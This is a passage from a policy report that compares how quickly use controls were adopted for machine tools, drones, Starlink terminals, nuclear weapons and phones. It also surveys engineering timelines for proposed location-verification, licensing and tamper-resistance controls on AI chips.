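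The war in Ukraine made resale a more urgent problem. Russia imported more than 22,000 foreign-made computer-controlled machines and components in 2023 and 2024 (Moiseienko, 2025, *Russia imported over 22,000 foreign-made CNC machines & components in 2023-2024*). But the response has mostly been licensing rules. Taiwan put 77 categories of machine tool under export control in March 2024 and later said that its machine tool exports to Russia had fallen to zero (WorldECR, 2024, *Taiwan says machine tool exports to Russia 'dropped to zero' after controls*), though that figure would not include machines sent through third countries. The Japanese builders' 2024 notice does not mention Russia, and the following year METI eased the rules for machines with detectors instead of requiring more detectors. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正* (2025) made such machines eligible for a bulk export licence to some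 countries.

### Drones: first a lock, then a number plate

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, introduced geofencing in 2013. The system compares a drone's satellite position with a map of restricted areas, such as airports, and blocks flight inside them. No American law required this. In 2015 Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a bill to require geofencing in every drone sold in the United States, but Leswing (2015) reported that it stalled.

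Congress chose a reporting mechanism instead. In July 2016 it directed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to develop standards for identifying drones and their operators remotely. A drone with remote identification broadcasts by radio its identity, its position and the position of its operator or take-off point. FAA (2023) compared this to a "digital license plate". Police can use the signal to find the pilot but not to stop the drone. The Chip Security Act takes the same approach to AI chips.

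The FAA published its final rule on remote identification in January 2021, and drone owners had until September 2023 to comply by buying a new drone with the feature built in or attaching a broadcast module to an old one. Manufacturers had not made nearly enough modules. According to JD Supra, the FAA estimated that almost 600,000 operators would still lack what they needed at the end of August 2023. The FAA's *Enforcement Policy Regarding Operator Compliance Deadline for Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* cited the shortage and excessive cost of modules as reasons for leniency until 16 March 2024. FAA (2024) warned that after that date operators could face fines or lose their pilot certificates.

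DJI then removed its lock. On 13 January 2025 it began updating its flight apps to turn its American no-fly zones into warning zones, after a similar change in Europe. DJI (2025) presented this as consistent with the FAA's aims for remote identification. Pilots now see a warning and decide whether to fly on (heise online, *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*). Those with official permission to fly in a restricted area gained most, since they no longer had to ask DJI to unlock the drone. Because the change needed only an app update, DJI could withdraw the twelve-year-old safeguard without recalling any drones.

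Remote identification does not fully replace geofencing. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) notes that owners can switch off remote identification on drones under 250 grams. The week before DJI stopped blocking flights, one of these small drones damaged the wing of an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. The drone may not have been broadcasting, and the FBI said it would have to find the pilot by other means. But DJI's geofencing was still in place, so the collision is also evidence that the older control had gaps.

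### Starlink: two years to decide, three days to enforce

Starlink is SpaceX's satellite internet service. Ukrainian forces use its portable terminals to communicate and to control drones. SpaceX has never officially sold Starlink in Russia, but Russian forces obtained terminals through third countries and registered them to front men, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026) reports that Russian forces were using terminals at fixed positions by the end of 2023.

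In February 2024, Ukrainian military intelligence publicly confirmed that Russian forces were using Starlink terminals. The next month, two members of the US Congress pressed SpaceX to explain how it would prevent this, so the recognition date is early 2024. Even so, Russian use had become widespread by 2025.

By December 2025 Russian forces were mounting Starlink terminals on attack drones at scale, which let operators steer the drones in real time despite Ukrainian jamming. On 26 January 2026 one of these drones circled over Kyiv for several hours. By 1 February SpaceX was automatically blocking terminals that moved at drone speeds, according to EMPR's *Fedorov Announces Starlink Terminal Verification in Ukraine and Fight Against Russian Drones* (2026). On 2 February Ukraine's cabinet ordered a "whitelist" of approved terminals, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches verification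 of Starlink terminals* (2026).

The Ukrainian government compiles the list, and SpaceX refuses service to any terminal in Ukraine whose identifiers are not on it. Civilians register at post offices or government service centres, while businesses and military units use separate channels. SpaceX had blocked most Russian terminals by 5 February, according to RBC-Ukraine. A blocked Starlink terminal has no other network to join, unlike a stolen phone on the American carriers' list.

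| Control | Effect on the device | Recognition to decision | Decision to enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation detector, as a METI requirement | Disables it | Nearly 22 years, if recognised in 1992 | At most 11 months |
| Drone remote identification | Reports its position | 4½ years | 3 years 2 months |
| Starlink list, against Russian use in general | Disables it | 2 years | 3 days |
| Starlink list, against Russian drones | Disables it | At most a few weeks | 3 days |

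SpaceX could act in three days because a Starlink terminal is useless without a live connection to its satellites. The company only had to change the rules on its own network, and the change applied to old and new terminals. This almost eliminated the fielding lag and the coverage lag. Remote identification took longer, partly because many older drones needed extra hardware. Timing-based location checks on AI chips would also need a connection, but a chip can keep computing without one unless its maker has designed it to stop.

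The terminals' connection did not shorten the delay in deciding to act. SpaceX could already block individual terminals in 2024, but for most of the two years before the whitelist, nobody made a binding decision to use that power across Ukraine.

Both sides reported an immediate effect on the battlefield. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said that Russian command had collapsed. He had an interest in saying so, but a pro-Kremlin blogger also admitted that Russian troops then had no alternative to Starlink (Kent, Vlasova and colleagues, 2026, *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine*). Another Russian blog played down the loss because radios still worked. The Insider's *No connection* reported that Ukrainian forces then retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week, but the timing alone does not show how much of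 that gain came from the block.

Russian forces soon found people willing to register terminals for them. Ukraine's security service said in July 2026 that one man had verified more than 1,000 terminals under other people's names, according to Censor.NET's *Russian agent detained who verified over 1,000 Starlink terminals for Russia*. UA.News' *Two Ukrainians registered Starlink accounts for Russian military personnel* (2026) reported that two other men had registered over 160 between them for $150 to $200 each. The authorities blocked all these terminals after discovering them. The whitelist cannot confirm that the person holding a terminal is its registered owner.

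### When the block hits the rightful user

The whitelist also cut off some Ukrainians. Tetiana Chornovol, a Ukrainian officer, said that two of her combat positions lost communications in February and her unit had to bring in another system. The problem affected units that had been late to register privately owned terminals, according to UNN's *Starlink terminals on the "whitelist" are working*. Even after registering, users could wait up to 48 hours for service, according to UNN's *How Starlink verification works in Ukraine*, which is a dangerous delay at the front.

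A more serious disruption began in mid-October 2026, when Ukrainian drone operators found that Starshield, SpaceX's military service, lost its connection when drones flew faster than about 160 kilometres an hour. Standard Starlink terminals on drones already had that limit, so operators used Starshield for faster missions. Ukraine needed the extra speed to intercept Russia's jet-powered attack drones. Nobody had warned the operators, and several missions failed, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026).

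On 24 October Ukraine's defence ministry said that connections were working at more than 400 kilometres an hour again (Krasnolutska, *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after disruptions to military ops*). The cap was back by 12 November, according to *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* (Zoria, 2026). Four days later, two soldiers told Cook that it was still in place (*The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, 2026).

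Nobody has accepted responsibility for the limits on Starshield. Musk accused Ukraine of breaking the terms of the civilian service by using it for lethal attacks, but he denied imposing the limits on Starshield and said its use was up to the US government. President Trump said he had not ordered them. According to President Zelensky, SpaceX denied there were any restrictions and blamed a technical problem, but he did not believe this explanation. The US government was pressing Ukraine at the time to stop striking Russian oil refineries, but it is unclear whether the limits were part of that pressure (Indian Express, *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine's drone warfare vulnerability*, 2026).

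A fault affects a drone pilot in the same way as a deliberate restriction, and the pilot can reverse neither. The owner of a Japanese machine tool is less exposed, because once the maker has unlocked the machine, it keeps working until someone moves it or sets off the detector. A Starlink terminal needs SpaceX's permission for as long as it is in use. That connection let SpaceX shut out Russian forces within days, but it meant SpaceX could also change Ukrainian forces' service without their agreement.

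## What separated the fast cases from the slow ones

The table lists seventeen controls. The first eleven are ordered from fastest to slowest by the time between recognition of the risk and a working control. The next two have no reliable starting date, and the other four never took hold. The last column gives the decision, fielding and coverage lags, in that order.

| Control | Recognised | Decided | First in use | Nine-tenths covered | Switched on | Lags |
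|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot in PCs | 2011 at the latest | Sep 2011 | Oct 2012 | Unknown | Oct 2012 | Unknown; 13 months; unknown |
| Apple's phone lock | Apr 2012 | Jun 2013 | Sep 2013 | About Jun 2014 (software only) | By default from Sep 2014 | 14 months; 3 months; 9 months |
| Starlink list in Ukraine | Feb 2024 | Feb 2026 | Feb 2026 | Feb 2026 | Feb 2026 | 2 years; 3 days; almost none |
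| Locks on nuclear weapons in Europe | Feb 1961 | Jun 1962 | Late 1962 to Dec 1964 | 1965 to 1976 | By Dec 1964 | 16 months; 3 to 30 months; 6 months to 14 years |
| California's phone mandate | Apr 2012 | Aug 2014 | By Jul 2015 | Unknown | Owner's choice | 28 months; up to 10 months; unknown |
| Nvidia's mining limit | Aug 2017 | Feb 2021 | Feb 2021 | Never | Feb 2021 to Oct 2022 | 3½ years; 1 week; never |
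| American missile submarines | Feb 1990 | 1992 or Jan 1993 | Summer 1997 | Summer 1997 | Oct 1997 | 2 to 3 years; 5 years; a few months |
| Drone remote identification | Jul 2016 | Jan 2021 | By Sep 2023 | Unknown | Mar 2024 | 4½ years; up to 2 years 8 months; unknown |
| Minuteman missiles | Aug 1963 at the latest | Unknown | 1977 | Unknown | 1977 | 14 years for the first two together |
| Security chip in PCs | 1999 | 2016 | By 2001 | Unknown | Oct 2021 | 17 years; none (chip came first); unknown |
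| Japanese relocation detector | Probably 1992 | Mar 2014 | By Dec 2007 | Unknown | By Feb 2015 as a rule | 22 years; none (detector came first); unknown |
| American strategic bombers | Unknown | Unknown | By 1996 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| DJI's drone geofencing | Unknown | By 2013 | 2013 | Unknown | 2013 to 2025 | Unknown |
| Clipper chip | Apr 1993 at the latest | Feb 1994 | 1993 | Never | Never widely | At least 10 months; none (chip came first); never |
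| Smart guns | 1996 at the latest | Dec 2002 (New Jersey) | On order from 2023, voluntary | Never | Never as a rule | At least 6 years; never under the law; never |
| Shoulder-fired missiles | Jun 2003 | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| British missile submarines | Never officially | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never |

American nuclear weapons in Europe did not all have permissive action links (PALs) until about 1976, ten years later than the 1964 installation schedules suggested. Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force, writes in his memoir *At the Abyss* (2004) that during a 1974 armed quarrel between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the defence secretary learned that many tactical nuclear weapons still had no PAL. Fitting the rest took about two more years. *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), a history Feaver edited with Peter Stein, says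 that about half the American weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical locks in 1981. The two accounts are consistent only if mechanical locks count as PALs, which would mean that some weapons had no lock of any kind in 1974.

Most of the variation in the table comes from how long it took to decide on a control. The known decision lags run from 14 months to 22 years, while the longest fielding lag is about five years. Several fielding lags understate the time needed, because companies such as Nvidia did much of the engineering before they announced anything. But in many of the slow cases, engineers had a usable device well before the decision, so slow invention cannot be the main explanation.

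### Who could give the order

A single owner ought to decide faster than a committee. Kennedy could order locks for every American weapon committed to NATO, and Apple could change its phones without asking other phone makers. The alliance behind the PC security chip let any of its 200 members hold up a decision.

But the American government also owned the Minuteman missiles, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) left their lock open for years without McNamara's knowledge. More advanced nuclear locks also stalled under the same owner. Stevens (2001), a retired Sandia engineer, writes in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, an internal history, that research Kennedy ordered in June 1962 had produced finished designs by 1965. But few new weapons were then in development, and none was due to use the lock. Sandia disbanded the team that had tried to break it and shelved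 the technology until a customer appeared.

A large buyer can also take years to set its own policy. The National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016) reports that an official from the defence secretary's office told a 2016 workshop on secure electronics that a new Pentagon-wide policy could take up to two years to write and two more to implement. An industry representative said suppliers could do nothing unless the contract spelled out the requirement. Single ownership therefore shortens the decision lag when someone near the top takes a personal interest. It does much less to speed up activation, which depends on the people who operate the device.

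### Shocks, and a device already on the shelf

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that officials and the public learn about at the same time. Thomas Birkland, who developed the idea in *After Disaster* (1997), argued that such events change policy most when organised groups are already prepared to use them.

Starlink fits this account well. Russian use had been known for two years, but Ukraine's cabinet acted within a week of the drone flight over Kyiv, and SpaceX already had the means to block terminals. Shoulder-fired missiles caused a longer and deadlier series of shocks, but governments had no lock that their armies would accept and agreed only to study one.

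Having a device ready may matter more than a shock. A congressional inspection prompted the European locks, with no disaster beforehand, and their key component came from an unrelated safety project. Sandia was fitting many weapons with sensors that kept the firing circuit disconnected until they detected the conditions of real use, such as a missile's acceleration. Soldiers place demolition charges by hand, which gives a sensor no such distinctive condition to detect. Donald Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented a switch that could solve this problem, because it would connect the circuit only after receiving a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon.

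Sandia staff described the switch to Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos laboratory at a routine briefing in 1960. That December Agnew went to Europe with the congressional inspectors, and after he returned he realised the switch could also keep a weapon locked until someone sent the right pulses. Stevens thinks Sandia was unusual in building hardware well before any user asked for it. He writes that many American institutes had ideas and many contractors built to order, but few organisations connected the two.

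Even a severe shock does little to change equipment already in use. Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation for years when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989. Within 17 months it passed a law requiring double hulls. Shipowners still needed decades to replace their ships, and the law let some single-hulled tankers keep trading until 2015. The 1974 quarrel is a partial exception, since it seems to have sped up the fitting of locks to existing weapons, which technicians could do without replacing the weapons.

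### Changing units already in use

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, before anyone knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so many units are in use that changing them is slow and expensive. A control that works on existing units, like Apple's software lock or Sandia's simple lock of 1962, avoids this problem.

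Old units may go unchanged even when it is possible to change them. Nvidia chose not to add its mining limit to cards people already owned, and manufacturers made too few identification modules for older drones.

Owners may also cite the age of their equipment to seek an exemption. A participant in the National Academies workshop said older weapon systems and modernisation programmes tended to bypass new protection rules because complying would mean reworking requirements, documents and contracts. The Air Force then kept fielding vulnerable systems with long service lives. Retrofitting can greatly shorten the coverage lag, but someone has to pay for it and accept complaints from existing owners.

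### Operators who expect to need the device in a hurry

The political scientist Peter Feaver adds a third demand to the planners' "always" and "never": nuclear weapons must stay under closer civilian control than other weapons. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers apply this demand to "pre-delegation", in which a president authorises commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if, for example, an attack has cut them off from Washington. From Eisenhower's presidency to Ford's, up to seven senior commanders held such authority.

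A lock whose code only the president holds would defeat this arrangement, because the commander needs to act when no code can arrive. The United States reportedly planned to revoke some or all of these authorisations in 1976, and SAC's new Minuteman panels followed in 1977. The timing suggests a connection, but no published document proves one.

Pre-delegation does not fully explain why Minuteman crews held their own code. A commander with advance authority needs the code, but the two officers in each launch centre do not, and SAC's headquarters could have kept it for them. The European weapons show that advance authority and locks could coexist. General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, had advance authority during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, after Kennedy had ordered locks for the weapons under Norstad's command.

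Operators had some technical reasons to worry. When the first PALs reached Europe, the batteries and chargers in the unlocking equipment developed reliability problems, and Sandia sent two engineers to help fix them. Stevens recalls that their presence eased some of the "extreme resentment" among the military. Wiesner may have been right that the locks would not make the weapons themselves less reliable, but a crew still could not use a locked weapon if the unlocking equipment had no power.

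Fear of failure lengthens the decision lag, and it can also lead operators to disable a control after they lose the argument over installing it, as happened later with the B61-5 bomb. The bomb had a switch that kept it safe in an accident until it received a special signal, but the ageing F-4 aircraft that carried it could not send that signal in flight. Stevens proposed that the loading crew send it at the last practical moment. The Air Force instead had crews bypass the switch when they loaded the bomb, so the aircraft stood on alert with one of the bomb's two main safety features out of use.

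### Users who gain and suppliers who can refuse

Apple's customers wanted their phones to be worthless to thieves, and this probably did more to get the anti-theft lock turned on than the prosecutors' campaign did. Institutions also accepted controls that benefited them. SAC accepted a working lock on Minuteman missiles when the lock let it staff launch centres more cheaply, and the Navy accepted a safe that gave captains a second proof that an order was genuine. The Clipper chip offered buyers little that free software did not, and almost nobody bought it.

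Two PC controls complicate the pattern. Businesses had a use for the security chip, yet most chips stayed off for years, while secure boot, which few people had asked for, took effect sooner because it was on by default. A benefit to users matters most when they have to act, and a good default can largely make up for the lack of one. Police officers would have benefited from guns that a suspect could not fire, but this did not lead them to adopt such guns while the available technology was too unreliable for them.

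A supplier that can withhold deliveries or service has leverage even over people who gain nothing from the control. Kennedy's halt on deliveries to allied forces gave Pentagon officials who opposed the halt a reason to support the locks, and SpaceX could deny service to an unapproved terminal. In both cases the supplier controlled something the other side needed continuously or expected soon.

Leverage has no effect until the supplier decides to use it. Japan's trade ministry could refuse export licences in 1992 but took nearly 22 years to demand relocation detectors. Nvidia had complete control over its own products but waited three and a half years to act, partly because miners were good customers. Once a supplier decides to act, leverage can make the fielding and coverage lags very short.

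### Deadlines in law

Economists and lawyers call a rule "technology-forcing" when it requires a result that industry cannot yet deliver. The standard American example is the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required carmakers to cut their main exhaust pollutants by about 90 per cent by the middle of the decade. David Gerard and Lester Lave studied the results in *Implementing Technology-Forcing Policies* (2005). Regulators and Congress postponed the limits several times, and the full limits on two of the three pollutants took effect only around 1981. But the deadline still brought catalytic converters into use quickly, and most new American cars had them by the 1975 model year.

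California's phone law worked similarly on a smaller scale, since Google added a lock to Android before the deadline. Google's task was easier than the carmakers' because Apple had already shown how to do it.

Opponents of New Jersey's smart-gun law could keep its countdown from starting, but a carmaker that did nothing in 1970 still faced the same deadline. A fixed deadline can also fail if there aren't enough parts and the regulator has to delay enforcement, as happened with drone identification.

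A deadline starts only after legislators or officials have made a decision, so it cannot shorten the decision lag. Drone regulators took four and a half years to turn an instruction from Congress into a final rule. A rule about new products also doesn't remove old ones. After the 1970 Act, drivers kept their existing cars, and the dirtier models left the roads only as they wore out.

### How much the comparison can bear

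The table's seventeen rows amount to only about a dozen independent cases, because four come from one country's nuclear forces and the two phone rows grew out of the same wave of thefts. That is a small number for comparing seven possible causes. Many of the cases are also on record because people argued about them in Congress, in court or in the press. Controls that manufacturers added quietly and nobody disliked are harder to find, and leaving them out makes controls look slower than they are. Controls look faster than they are when the record omits dangers that officials saw but never wrote down.

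Several possible causes also often occur in the same case. Apple was the only maker of its phones, could change phones already sold, had customers who wanted the lock and was under pressure from prosecutors, so we can't tell from that case which factor mattered most. Comparing similar cases helps somewhat. In the same decade and using the same laboratories, the US government ordered locks quickly for its nuclear weapons in Europe but delayed them for Minuteman missiles. Even these two cases differed in more than one way. Foreign crews handled many of the weapons in Europe, which made the danger easier for Congress to see, and Minuteman crews expected to have less time to fire.

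The exact recognition date makes little difference to the decision lag for the European locks. Los Alamos sent the Atomic Energy Commission a memorandum on the need for coded locks on 5 January 1961, six weeks before Holifield's letter reached Kennedy. Kennedy's directive on securing the weapons "against unauthorized use" is dated 6 April 1961 in the Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM LIST*. The lag is 17 months from the memorandum and 14 from the directive. The recognition date matters far more in other cases. If Japanese officials first took resale seriously in 2005, for example, their decision lag falls from 22 years to nine.

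The American record also depends on how a use control is defined. Bellovin (2004) objected in *The secret code is 00000000* that Blair's account of the Minuteman code confused PALs, which lock the weapon, with separate systems that control its launch. If a use control had to be a lock inside the weapon, neither the 1977 Minuteman panel nor the submarine safe would count, and the record would look considerably worse.

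The dates also don't measure how well a control worked, and they make the fast cases look somewhat more successful than they were, because some of the quickest controls were weak. Nvidia's first mining limit failed in less than a month. Sandia's first coded switch was noisy, and although a two-week attempt at a National Security Agency facility to work out the code from the sound failed, a Sandia engineer then found a way to do it. Accepting a weak lock was still reasonable, because waiting for a stronger one would have left weapons unlocked for years longer.

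### A rough range

Fourteen of the seventeen cases have both a usable recognition date and a known outcome. In six, a working control arrived between about one and four years after recognition, usually because one party could impose the change and engineers had most of the device ready. Five more took between about eight and 23 years, generally because operators resisted, agencies moved slowly or an installed control stayed switched off. In the remaining three, the control never took hold. The median for all fourteen is a little under eight years, but it could shift by years if a few of the recognition dates are wrong.

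These times measure only how long it took for the first control to work or for a rule to take effect. Covering nine-tenths of the stock took days for Starlink, about nine months for the software that carried Apple's lock, and possibly 14 years for the nuclear weapons in Europe. Nvidia never came close to that share. We can't use these cases to estimate the odds for a new device, because they aren't a random sample and the mix of causes will differ.

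## How long each kind of AI chip control takes to engineer

Some proposed controls for AI chips are software that a manufacturer could send to chips already in use, while others are circuits that would have to be built into chips not yet designed. The quickest are estimated to take about a year, and the slowest have no published estimate. The time needed depends mostly on how much of the hardware has to change and how well the control must resist an owner willing to spend money on breaking it.

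In April 2026 Ansari rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms for governing AI chips. The ratings are based on technology readiness levels (TRLs), which run from 1 for a bare idea to 9 for a product proven in use. "Near-term" covers levels 4 to 6, where the remaining work is engineering. "Requires R&D" covers levels 2 and 3, where an idea is plausible but has no working prototype. Where published sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view.

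Ansari rated eight of the mechanisms as deployable now, at least in some form, and none of the eight changes the chip. They include export controls, inspections of data centres and cloud providers' billing records. Designs that change the chip, its software or its casing are all less ready:

| Design | What has to change | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Software on the chip, plus a network of servers | Near-term |
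| Firmware operating licence | Firmware | Near-term on existing security features; requires R&D to resist a determined attacker |
| Tamper-resistant security module | Parts on or around the chip | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processor | A second processor and a sealed enclosure | Requires R&D |
| Embedded security blocks | The chip itself | Requires R&D |
| Dynamic throttling | The chip's memory system | Published later; the closest entry, remote slowdown, requires R&D |

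### Checking where a chip is

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Because the number changes with each check, nobody can pass by replaying an old reply.

Suppose the reply arrives after 20 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so in that time they cover 4,000 kilometres. The signal had to go out and come back, so the chip is at most half that distance away:

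(200,000 km/s × 0.020 s) ÷ 2 = 2,000 km

A circle of that size around a server in Singapore covers all of Malaysia and none of mainland China, so the check would have exposed the smuggler who moved 2,400 chips from a Malaysian data centre to China. But that radius assumes the signal travels through fibre. Radio signals are faster, at almost 300,000 kilometres a second, so a smuggler who used radio links for the whole route could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, which brings Guangzhou into range. A cautious verifier would use the larger radius and put servers closer to the chips.

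A slow network or an indirect cable route can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. An honest owner may therefore fail the test and have to repeat it with another server. Each reply places the chip within a circle around the server, so replies to several servers narrow its location to the area where the circles overlap.

For location checks, the chip needs a well-protected private key and a way to sign messages with it. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip already has a trusted execution environment that could do this. Ansari also cites Brass and Aarne, who estimated that the system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. They thought it feasible "in the near future". *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a blog post from Forecasting AI Futures, lists location checks among the controls that firmware updates could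 deliver within months, though without strong security.

Location verification only reports the result of the test, so a chip that fails keeps working. Brass and Aarne also describe "region locking", which needs a lock as well as a timer because the chip must stop working if it cannot verify its location.

### A licence delivered by firmware

The simplest lock is an operating licence delivered as a firmware update. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out how a minimal version would operate.

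Each licence is a small file, signed by a regulator, that names one chip and allows it a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace its work. Petrie's example allows a million billion cycles. Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip that runs at 1.41 billion cycles a second, would use them up in about eight days. The chip works through these steps:

1. When it starts up, or when its allowance runs out, it looks in its memory for a licence.
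2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that its serial number is higher than that of any licence already used, that the allowance is a sensible number and that the regulator's signature is genuine.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally while the meter counts down.
4. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error and does no computing until it receives one that does.

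Ansari describes a less restrictive version from RAND, in which a chip with an expired licence drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track the time a chip is in use. Counting arithmetic operations would allow finer rules, such as a cap on the size of a training run. The H100 already has counters for these operations, but Ansari considers them a weak basis for a control because engineers meant them for debugging and they are accessible through the firmware.

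The chip must run only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, or the owner could write a version without the licence check. It also needs rollback protection, a counter that can only go up, so that the owner can't reinstall firmware from before the check existed. It needs memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner can't rewrite, or one licence would work for ever. Petrie inferred from a product brief that the H100 has all of these, but Nvidia publishes little about them.

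Permanent memory may be the tightest constraint. Chips can keep permanent records by burning fuses, and Petrie guessed that tens or hundreds of them might be spare. If each licence burns one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and a working life of five years needs licences that last about 18 days each. A smuggler could then use a chip for up to 18 days after the regulator decided to cut it off. An owner who saved up licences could keep using the chip for longer, so Petrie suggests regulators ask for proof that the chip has used its old licences before issuing new ones.

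Petrie roughly estimated three months for a proof of concept, six for a sturdier version and, in the best case, twelve until the firmware reached new and existing chips. A more secure version in hardware could follow in two to four years and use the same licences. These figures depend on chip details that manufacturers keep secret. They also depend on someone having the authority to issue licences and being able to make existing owners install the update.

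Petrie compared the work with Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining and thought a licence check would probably be simpler, because the chip does not have to distinguish one kind of computation from another. That is a fair point about how long the firmware takes to write, but the first version of the mining limit lasted less than a month, even though it only had to stop people who wanted to mine coins. Petrie acknowledged that a firmware licence would be open to physical attack, and relied on such attacks being too expensive or unreliable to repeat on thousands of chips.

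### Protection against the chip's owner

Today's AI chips have security features designed for cloud computing, where several customers share one company's machines and the company keeps strangers out of the building. But a smuggler owns the chip, can spend months alone with it and may be able to hire specialists. A RAND report that Ansari quotes found that the H100's features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

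How strong the protection must be depends on who holds the chip. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and Forecasting AI Futures matches each to a kind of control. If the holder is unlikely to attack the hardware, a firmware update is enough. If the holder might cheat in secret but admits inspectors, the hardware has to be tamper-evident. If the holder refuses inspectors, the hardware has to defeat attacks by itself.

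CNAS proposed moving through these stages in order, with a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the firmware was genuine and up to date and, where the rules required it, that the operating licence was valid. It would block the chip if either check failed, so an owner could not stay on old firmware to exploit a flaw that an update had fixed.

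AI chips already had some of the needed parts in 2024, and CNAS thought manufacturers could supply most of the rest with moderate effort. It expected tamper protection to be the main difficulty and estimated that this work would take 18 months to four years.

Tamper protection takes so long to engineer partly because its sensors must work at all times. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo seeking research on secure AI chips, lists several kinds of sensor, including a fine mesh around the chip that registers a break if someone drills through it, and radio waves inside the case whose pattern changes if someone opens it. The sensors need power even when the chip is in a crate on a ship, so the memo suggests batteries or a power supply during shipping, like that used for refrigerated cargo. It also suggests responding to an intrusion with nanothermite,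 a mixture that burns hot enough to destroy the chip. The enclosure also has to let heat out, and a false alarm could ruin an expensive chip, so engineers would need to test it for a long time before anyone bought it.

The CNAS estimate assumes that leading chip companies do the work. According to Forecasting AI Futures, these companies have not led on tamper protection so far, although start-ups such as Tamper Sec are developing parts to add to existing servers. The blog interprets the full CNAS timetable as giving four to eight years for chips that could withstand attacks by a state, but CNAS's own summary applies the shorter range to tamper-proofing as well. Anyone planning against a hostile government would be safer treating four years as the early end of the range.

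Ansari argues that the protection can be imperfect, as long as breaking it costs companies and criminals more than complying, and a state that attacks its own chips leaves evidence. A government laboratory could open up a single chip, but doing the same to thousands would be far too expensive. Ansari compares this standard to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs of cheating.

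The comparison holds for a treaty whose members admit inspectors. It is much weaker for smuggling, the risk behind current American legislation, because no inspector will visit a smuggled chip to check its seals. Tamper evidence is quicker to build, but countering smuggling requires tamper resistance, or at least enough of it to make breaking each chip unprofitable.

The American military has a related problem, since an enemy can capture equipment in the field. The Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes GUARD, a prototype project led by the defence contractor Northrop Grumman. It joins an Nvidia GPU to a security component that must confirm the surroundings are safe before the GPU can process critical information. GUARD is a funded attempt at a hardware use control for an AI chip, but it protects the owner's data from intruders rather than restricting the owner's use of the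 chip.

### A second processor that checks the work

The locks described so far control only whether a chip may run, but the proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) would also control what the chip runs. It would place a second processor, the guarantee processor, between the AI chip and everything outside the enclosure, so that all data and instructions have to pass through it.

The guarantee processor could, for example, count the arithmetic operations in a training run. Processors on thousands of chips could then combine their counts into one signed statement that the developer had stayed below an agreed limit, without revealing anything else about the model. Under stricter settings, the processor would block a run that exceeded the limit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* leaves open who would set the rules, which could be anyone from the chip's owner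 to a group of governments.

If the chip's owner misses a compulsory firmware update, due perhaps every three months, the guarantee processor blocks the chip until the owner installs it. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a separate system erases the secret keys and can permanently disable the chip by blowing fuses. That system isn't connected to the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely.

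No matter how well the processor works, it cannot detect why someone is running a computation. A search for security holes in software looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish between hardware built into the chip, hardware added later, firmware changes and software changes. One of their options would reuse the network interface controller, which connects a server to other machines, as the guarantee processor for a whole server or a small group of servers. Locks, seals and cameras would replace a sophisticated enclosure. This should be quicker to build, but the controller would have access only to data entering or leaving the server.

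*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* says only that a high standard of physical security and advanced checking methods "could take several years". Forecasting AI Futures cites an estimate from another report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees that parts added to existing chips could be in use within two to four years if integration went smoothly. Speed might complicate integration, because everything the chip sends or receives has to pass through the guarantee processor. Ansari found no published figure for how much this would slow the chip down.

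Other rules are further from being ready. The guarantee processor could require several governments to approve a large training run, much like the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. Ansari rates this as speculative, partly because nobody has settled what happens if one government does not respond. Britain left locks off its missile submarines because of a similar problem.

Ansari gives the same rating to chips that exchange data at high speed only with an approved group of other chips. This limit is meant to stop people from secretly assembling a large cluster. But developers have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, on computers on different continents connected by ordinary internet. These models are small by leading companies' standards, but if these training methods improve, a limit on fast connections could be obsolete before engineers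 finish it.

### The forecast of prototypes by the end of 2025

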